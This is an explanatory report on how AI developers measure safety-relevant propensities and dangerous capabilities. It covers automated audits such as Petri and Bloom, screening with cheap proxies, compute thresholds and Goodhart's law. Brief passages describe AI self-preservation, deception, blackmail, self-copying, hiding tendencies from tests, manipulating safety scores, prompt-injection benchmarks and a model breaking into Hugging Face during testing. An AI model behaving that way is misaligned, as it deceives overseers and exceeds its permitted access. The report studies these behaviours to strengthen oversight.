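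*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of tests for propensities more closely related to safety. Its 8,376 questions cover 28 propensities, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote each question to fit a particular band of levels, and another rated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

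An error of one level can greatly change a model's chance of success. In the gambling example, raising the upper limit from 1 to 2 would increase that chance from 54% to 85% for a model with a risk aversion of 1. Errors in individual questions may average out over hundreds of questions, but only if they aren't all in the same direction. Romero and colleagues compared only the bands and didn't use the new questions to measure any model's propensities, so the questions' forecasting value is unknown.

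### Automated audits

Writing good test situations by hand takes researchers a long time, and language models can now do much of it. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that does this. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then simulates the user, creates simulated tools and their results, and adapts to what the tested model does. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse.

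Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 instructions. Two auditor models ran each instruction once on every tested model, and three judges scored each of the 362 resulting transcripts, for 1,086 sets of scores per model. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the instructions give a model the opportunity to misbehave. The same model would get higher deception scores if half the instructions offered a chance to deceive someone than if a tenth did.

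*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic released two months after Petri, measures one chosen behavior in more depth. In the first stage, a model analyzes the researcher's description of the behavior. The second stage produces many scenarios, the third acts them out with the tested model, and in the fourth a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models on four behaviors, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions, with three sets of 100 transcripts per model and behavior. They designed and generated all four tests in only a few days.

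Both tools are already part of serious evaluations. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, now develops Petri, which also includes Bloom.

The choice of auditor can change the results considerably. Gupta and colleagues prompted a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation and compared it with the same model without the prompt. Most auditors found a difference of about 6 points on the 10-point scale, but GPT-5 found a difference of about 1. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that how well an auditor draws out a behavior can also depend on the background material it receives.

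Rankings can change too. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Claude models favor themselves when judging, and varied how much the auditor reasoned. Agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased throughout, while the other models changed places. A developer could rely on such a test to identify a clear outlier but not to rank models that behave similarly.

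### Do audit scores forecast behavior in use?

The strongest evidence that small behavioral tests can forecast the results of costly evaluations comes from OpenAI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They had 15 models from four companies write the next reply, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings correlated at 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

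Results from invented high-stakes scenarios and mostly short, ordinary chats agree surprisingly closely. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behavior in dangerous situations. Alternatively, common faults such as making things up or agreeing too readily may determine much of a model's overall Petri score, in which case the agreement would show little about rare, serious failures. Release dates could also account for part of the correlation, since newer models tended to do better on both measures.

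WildChat is itself a proxy for real use, so Sheahan and Carroll compared five OpenAI models' failure rates on about 100,000 WildChat conversations with their failure rates in actual ChatGPT use. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. When the models were ranked on each kind of failure, the two rankings correlated at 0.57 on average. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The link between Petri and real use is therefore well supported for ordinary chat but weak for agents, which many Petri scenarios imitate.

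Petri easily detects large differences in safety. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Petri's overall "concerning" score separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99.

Smaller differences are harder to detect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trained four versions of GPT-4.1 on chat data filtered in different ways. These versions scored between 2.91 and 3.04 on Petri's 10-point scale, compared with 2.82 for the original model. Multiple-choice tests gave different results. The researchers suspect that short conversations don't put enough sustained pressure on a model to reveal a tendency acquired in training, though they didn't test this.

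None of these checks compares a model's Petri or Bloom score with the failures the model later causes as an agent. That would require a back-test like Apollo's, with real incidents or long agent runs as the outcomes to predict.

### Do scenario tests measure what they name?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, an extraversion questionnaire has construct validity if people with high scores are more outgoing. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that many safety tests lack construct validity because they describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do.

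Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that learns its developer will replace it tomorrow. In a questionnaire, the model is told this and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at the same company would see an email about the new version among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire-safety policy. It would have to notice that the email was about its own replacement, think of copying itself, and carry out a series of commands while responding to whatever happened. It would also have memory and planning software that the questionnaire leaves out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests as agents. The difference between answering and acting also matters for the studies that found a weak link between questionnaires and behavior, because some of the "behavior"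 they measured was only an answer to a short scenario.

Critics also question how researchers interpret dramatic results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It finds that scheming studies often lack clear hypotheses and control conditions, though it doesn't argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that the experiments don't resemble real use closely enough, but concludes that they still point to concerning behavior.

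Tests of models acting as agents can also measure something other than what their names suggest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and judge whether the actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. The table shows four of the models, with higher scores meaning safer.

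| Model | Recognizes harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score in the table's first column. A model gets the same AgentHarm credit for refusing a task as for trying and failing, so a small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. On R-Judge, a model that called every record unsafe would get an official score of 0.690, higher than five real models that could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

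Correlations from a few models were also misleading. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognizing harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among all 18, the correlation was 0.02.

One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, did forecast a related behavior. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, though the true value could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so this supports a narrow claim about compliance rather than a broad one about safety. But in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

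The best reply to the objection is to make the tests more realistic and then try them on models known to have the tendency, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend. To make Petri more realistic, its developers rewrote the scenarios and added a program that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But some models then took less initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave had become harder to notice. A lower score after such a change could therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity rather than that it resisted.

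Researchers can check a test's validity by creating a model with the tendency and seeing whether the test detects it. Gupta and colleagues did this with ten unusual behaviors, such as flattery and deliberately poor research. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself just as often. The judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with the researchers' own scores on 40 transcripts. Human raters gave Petrova and Burden's scenarios an average of 4.17 out of 5 for how well they tested the intended behavior.

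These results show that scenario tests can detect a tendency when it is strong. A model instructed to flatter everyone is much easier to identify than one made slightly more flattering by training. A harder check would create the tendency at several strengths, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did with their seven prompts, and find the weakest level that the test can detect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that even a test validated this way could fail on a model that recognizes the test and hides the tendency.

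## Deciding from a cheap test whether to run the full evaluation

A developer can use a proxy as a screen, giving every model a cheap test and running the full evaluation only on models with concerning scores. Doctors do something similar when they follow a positive blood test with a biopsy. The full evaluation reveals the screen's false alarms but not its misses, because models that pass the screen get no further test.

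### What developers do now

Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as guidelines for when to assess a model and how the results affect its development and release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has two stages. The first, the "leading indicator assessment", uses benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. None of the listed abilities is specific to weapons or hacking. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft tests it for dangerous capabilities, using adversarial testing, extra training and added tools to find the most it can do. Microsoft then rates the risk from low to critical, and a high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before release.

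Microsoft runs the screen during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before release, then at least every six months. It screens every model covered by the frontier AI laws of the EU, California or New York, and any model it fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign for now but intends to move toward direct tests of dangerous capabilities. Direct tests would help with models trained heavily on one skill, because general benchmarks can underestimate them. Microsoft's framework doesn't give a score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities, so outsiders can't estimate the screen's miss rate.

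OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may be dangerous. A "deep dive" then gathers stronger evidence, for example through expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If no score reaches its threshold, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deep dive whenever it wants more evidence, regardless of the scores.

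OpenAI wants these evaluations to have high recall, meaning that they catch a large share of the models that have reached a threshold, but its framework sets no target for recall. Smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model that OpenAI has found to be below the "High" danger level ordinarily skip this process and need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability.

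OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still separates the evaluations used to assess High and Critical capabilities from "additional informational assessments".

Anthropic has used a capability index to check for a different danger, that AI might be speeding up AI research. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 15 points a year and then by 30, the ratio would be 2. The table shows the results from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

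| Model where the slope changes | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Progress sped up whichever model Anthropic chose as the breakpoint, but the size of the change depended heavily on that choice. A later breakpoint leaves fewer models to determine the second slope, so one unusually strong model can change it a lot. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to research by people, but the index alone can't support that conclusion because it measures only how fast models improved.

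Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. OpenAI also has an internal version of the index, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the system card.

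The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lets a developer skip evaluation by independent outside experts for a particular risk if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different risks, knows of no difference between the models that would increase the risk, and finds that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks.

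The benchmark condition is fairly strict, because the new model has to match or fall below the old one on every test. If two models were equally capable and chance alone decided which scored higher on each of five tests, the new model would meet the condition only about 3% of the time. The Code does allow a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The comparison also depends on the old model's full evaluation being correct. If that evaluation missed a danger, the same mistake would carry over to every model judged similar.

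Developers sometimes make the same kind of comparison between two settings of one model. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which uses more computing to answer each question, because it considered the standard setting's results strong proxies for the pro setting's. Relying on such proxies is reasonable for some behaviors but riskier for capabilities, since AISI found that a larger computing budget could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon on cyber tasks.

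Vague cutoffs are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit on risk, a company has no principled way to decide how many dangerous models its screen may miss.

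### How many dangerous models a screen misses

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and runs the full evaluation on the 200 with the highest proxy scores. If proxy scores and danger both follow a bell curve, and the full evaluation is always correct, the correlation between proxy scores and danger determines how many dangerous models the developer finds.

| Correlation | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models fully evaluated |
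|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 49 | 149 |
| 0.8 | 79 | 21 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 | 109 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the screen misses about a fifth of the dangerous models. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the dangerous models are those above 1.28 on the full evaluation, and they average about 1.75. A model at 1.75 has an expected proxy score of 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.40, well above the 0.84 cutoff for the top fifth. But individual proxy scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.6, so some dangerous models fall below the cutoff.

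With a correlation of 0.5, a typical dangerous model has an expected proxy score of 0.88, almost exactly at the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The screen therefore has close to a 50% chance of flagging it.

The dangerous models that a good proxy misses are mostly those just past the danger line. At a correlation of 0.8, the screen misses 38% of models at the danger line but less than 5% of models at the level that only one in 100 exceeds. A weak proxy offers much less protection against the most dangerous models. At a correlation of 0.5, the screen misses 36% of models at that higher level.

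The developer can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the test's cutoff. To miss only 5% of them, it would have to fully evaluate about 38% of all models if the test's correlation with the full evaluation is 0.8, and about 72% if the correlation is 0.5, which would save little more than a quarter of the cost.

Real danger may not follow a bell curve, and its relation to the proxy may not be a straight line. Apollo's back-test is therefore a more realistic check, because it counted misses directly. In that test, the precursor tests missed too many models to be used for high-risk decisions.

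### Why the correlation falls among frontier models

Researchers usually measure a proxy's correlation across a wide range of models, but a developer uses the proxy to choose between models that are much more alike. The correlation is lower in the narrower group even if the proxy works exactly as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation in the wide group and *u* is the spread of proxy scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group is

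*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

The formula assumes that, in both groups, the same straight line links proxy and danger and models scatter around it by the same amount. The table starts with a correlation of 0.8 and again assumes that a tenth of the group is dangerous and that the top fifth gets the full evaluation.

| Spread of proxy scores | Correlation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| As wide as in the original study | 0.80 | 21% |
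| Half as wide | 0.55 | 44% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.32 | 62% |

Among similar models, the true differences in danger are smaller, but the part of the danger that the proxy can't explain stays the same size. The proxy therefore ranks similar models less reliably, just as a bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram or two can tell adults from children but can't reliably rank ten jockeys by weight.

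Even a very good proxy correlates less strongly with the full evaluation when the models are more alike. Ho and colleagues' capability index explained 85% of the variance in METR's time horizons, a correlation of about 0.92. Among models with a quarter of the original spread, that correlation would fall to about 0.51, and the screen would miss nearly half of the dangerous models.

A small difference in a proxy can accompany a large difference in danger. Only about 4 points on the ECI separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, the first model to break into AISI's hardest practice network. A cutoff between their scores would have distinguished the two models, but nobody could have known where to put it before AISI ran the full evaluation.

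### What a miss costs

A false alarm costs the developer one unnecessary evaluation and perhaps a delayed release. A miss can put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs. The right cutoff depends on how these costs compare. Running the full evaluation is worthwhile when

chance that the model is dangerous × cost of a miss > cost of the evaluation,

assuming that the evaluation finds the danger and the developer then prevents the harm. In the example with 1,000 models, a model right at the cutoff has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.8. Evaluating only the top fifth is therefore sensible if a miss costs about six times as much as an evaluation.

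For catastrophic risks, the ratio is probably much higher. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a missed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the expected cost of a miss is $100 million, more than 50 times the cost of the $1.9 million biology trial. A developer who accepted these figures would run even that trial on any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. That would be about half of all models at a correlation of 0.8, and about 85% at 0.5. The 1 in 1,000 is only a guess, but the cutoff on the cheap test changes slowly with it, and a developer would need a very low figure to justify evaluating only the top fifth.

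OpenAI had a serious miss in 2026, though in monitoring rather than in a formal test. One of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

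OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Monitoring takes an estimated 20% as much computing as the runs being monitored, so roughly that much is wasted when a run didn't need monitoring. After the break-in and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and had to rebuild many of its research environments with stronger security. These disruptions had more than one cause, but they suggest why OpenAI would now rather monitor too many runs than too few.

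### The case for screening

The miss rates look less discouraging when compared with picking models at random for full evaluation. Few developers could fully evaluate every checkpoint, fine-tuned version and update. If a developer has 100 models and can afford 20 evaluations, picking at random will find 20% of the dangerous models on average, while picking with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 will find 51%.

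Screening also lets developers test more often. OpenAI argues that evaluations have to keep up because advances in reasoning now allow it to improve models frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. A year-long laboratory trial is too slow for this, but an automated test can run on every version, including small updates that might otherwise be released untested.

A positive screen during pretraining also gives a developer time to recruit experts, strengthen safeguards or build a harder test before release. AISI needed five months to build its hardest practice network, so a warning that comes only once the model is finished may leave evaluators too little time to prepare. Even a false alarm has some value, because the tests and safeguards can be reused for a later model.

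Repeating one screen at several stages adds less protection than using independent tests. If a screen missed 49% of dangerous models and its results at four stages were independent, a dangerous model would pass all four only about 6% of the time. But if the screen's benchmarks leave out the dangerous skill, they will probably miss it at every stage. Adding a different kind of test helps more. Two proxies that each correlate at 0.5 with the danger, and whose errors are independent, have a combined correlation of 0.63, which would reduce the miss rate from 49% to about 38%. If the two proxies correlate with each other at 0.8, the combined correlation is only 0.53.

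A developer also needs to check how well its screen works. If it fully evaluates only models with high proxy scores, it will never find the dangerous models that the screen cleared. It might catch some by fully evaluating a few cleared models chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.5, about 6% of the cleared models in the example are dangerous, so 20 random checks would have a 72% chance of finding at least one. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance would be 41%. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, and these deep dives could serve the same purpose if they include models with low scores.

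### Ruling out and ruling in

A screening test has to rule out danger, so it works best when it is easier than the dangerous task and any dangerous model should pass it. For example, a model that fails basic questions about viruses can be cleared, but one that answers them correctly still needs further investigation.

An easy test stops being useful for ruling out danger when nearly every model passes it. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that 99% of dangerous models pass an easy test. At first, 40% of harmless models also pass. More than half of all models then fail, and a model that fails has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the test safely clears many models. A few years later, 98% of harmless models pass the same test. Only about 2% of all models now fail, and a model that passes has a 10.1% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 10% the developer assumed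 before the test.

For this reason, Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This lets the screen distinguish between strong models, but Microsoft has to keep replacing benchmarks. A new benchmark has no record of full-evaluation results to compare its scores with, so nobody knows at first how well it correlates with danger or where to put the cutoff.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too highly on Anthropic's tests for the company to keep using them to rule out that the model could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model couldn't fully do the job. METR estimated the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the upper limit of the estimate was 60 hours because so few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the model. Kinniment and colleagues concluded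 in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Hard tests, by contrast, are more informative when a model passes than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-defended network by itself, that is direct evidence of a dangerous ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, better prompts or a larger budget. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound. A developer who clears a model because it failed a hard test is assuming that the evaluators tried as hard as a real attacker would.

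OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert opinion, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. A model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began monitoring all tool-assisted use of Astra that day. By September 1, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The additional monitoring was in place more than three weeks before this confirmation because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger.

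Developers should be equally careful not to treat a positive screen as proof. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* separates preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. If Amazon had relied only on the quality of the model's instructions, it would have reported four dangers, but the trial confirmed only one.

### Training compute as a screen

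The cheapest screen of all requires no test. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. A common rule for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token on 40 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Later training adds to the total.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The model in the example is over the EU's threshold but under California's.

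Compute has advantages as a screen. A model can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test, and the developer knows before training starts that the rules will probably apply. Small companies and university researchers can see at once that most of their models are exempt. But different developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues had to fit a separate line for each model family.

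The threshold of 10^26 operations looks too high for a safety screen, judging by figures that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, posted on X in December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported his statement that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably fewer. The figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

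A regulator that looked only at whether each model exceeded 10^26 operations would therefore clear some of the most capable models of 2026. California's law could still cover Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one model above that line counts as a frontier developer, and McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models, not all. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26. The gap matters more for a company whose best model used, say, 8 × 10^25 operations. That company could match the frontier Claude models below the line without having trained any model above it.

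McCandlish's figures are less informative about the EU's threshold, because a model could use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25. The EU's lower threshold also produces more false alarms, but a false alarm at this stage leads to an assessment rather than a ban.

Any fixed compute threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to catch if training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If efficiency tripled every year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about two years to keep catching the same capability. More developers could then train models above the threshold, so it would exempt fewer small projects.

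Proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centers face a similar difficulty. backslashN argues that if frontier models need less compute than people assumed, centers too small to monitor could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure doesn't show. Both could be right about different capabilities, since a model that can help with hacking may need far less compute than one that can automate AI research.

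Compute thresholds also affect the company screens, because Microsoft uses the laws' definitions to decide which models to benchmark. A dangerous model then gets a full evaluation only if it meets a legal threshold and the benchmarks flag it. If the legal threshold covered 80% of dangerous models and the benchmarks flagged 79% of those, only about 63% would reach the full evaluation. Microsoft reduces this problem by including models covered by any of the three laws, so the EU's lower threshold can bring in models that California's leaves out. A regulator could reduce it further by also requiring an assessment of any model that scores above a set level on a capability index, however little compute its developer used.

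## What happens when the cheap measure becomes a target

A proxy becomes harder to trust once a company or regulator uses it to decide which models need a full evaluation. Developers then have a reason to change their models' scores, and they can often do so without making the models any safer.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the simpler version that most people now call Goodhart's law: when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

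### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the problem. A remedy for one form may not help with another.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Suppose a developer gives ten checkpoints a safety test and releases the one with the highest score. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with behavior in use, that checkpoint will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the test but only about 0.8 above it in use. With 100 checkpoints, the figures are 2.5 and 1.25. The developer still gains by choosing this way, but the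 winning score overstates safety, and does so more as the number of checkpoints grows. A forecaster who knows the correlation can correct for this by discounting the score.

Selecting for high scores does more damage when the measure has rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing a high score still gives a better result on average. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, higher scores can go with worse results among the top scorers.

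Rare scoring errors can mislead a developer who picks the version of a model with the highest test score. Suppose 1,000 versions have an average true safety of 50, typically varying by 5 points, and the test is usually off by 2. In ten of the versions, a fault in the marking program adds 30 points to the test score. Those ten will usually take the top ten places, and the highest scorer will have a true safety of about 57, compared with about 65 if there were no fault.

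In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary models but not at the extremes. Among models with similar judgment, one that refuses more harmful requests may well be safer. But a developer who maximizes the refusal score can end up with a model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a drug. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate has the same weakness, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the proxy can suddenly stop tracking the goal.

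Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but selecting for length alone gives longer answers that are no better. In a safety test, careful models might add more warnings to their answers. If a developer then trained a model to add a warning to every answer, a score that counted warnings would rise even though any harmful instructions in the answers stayed the same.

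In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* cites the example of British-ruled India, where bounties for dead cobras led people to farm the snakes. In AI safety, a developer might manipulate a score to avoid delaying a release, or the model itself could manipulate it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

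### A proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to decide when developers should pause. He measures it as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in a text. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and a value of 0.69 means about 50%.

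David Manheim, who also co-wrote the paper on Goodhart's law, quotes the core of Pachocki's argument in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly as models get better at compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well by then, because models will more often recognize when they are being evaluated or trained.

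Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Loss has some advantages over the proxies in earlier sections. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on loss also keeps working when training becomes more efficient, unlike a threshold on training compute.

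Pachocki published OpenAI's figures with the proposal, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same withheld text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the earlier rate and a little over one year at the new rate.

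Cotra has described perplexity as a natural measure to track and set limits on. METR's analysts call the acceleration very striking, but its size is less certain than its direction, because the fit estimates two slopes and a breakpoint from only 13 models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the withheld sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

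### What Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from evaluations that developers can act on, and leave out progress made after pretraining. Also, nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable.

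Manheim explains that comparison is hard partly because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has a log-perplexity of 0.69, already within the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. A per-token limit would therefore stop Anthropic well before OpenAI.

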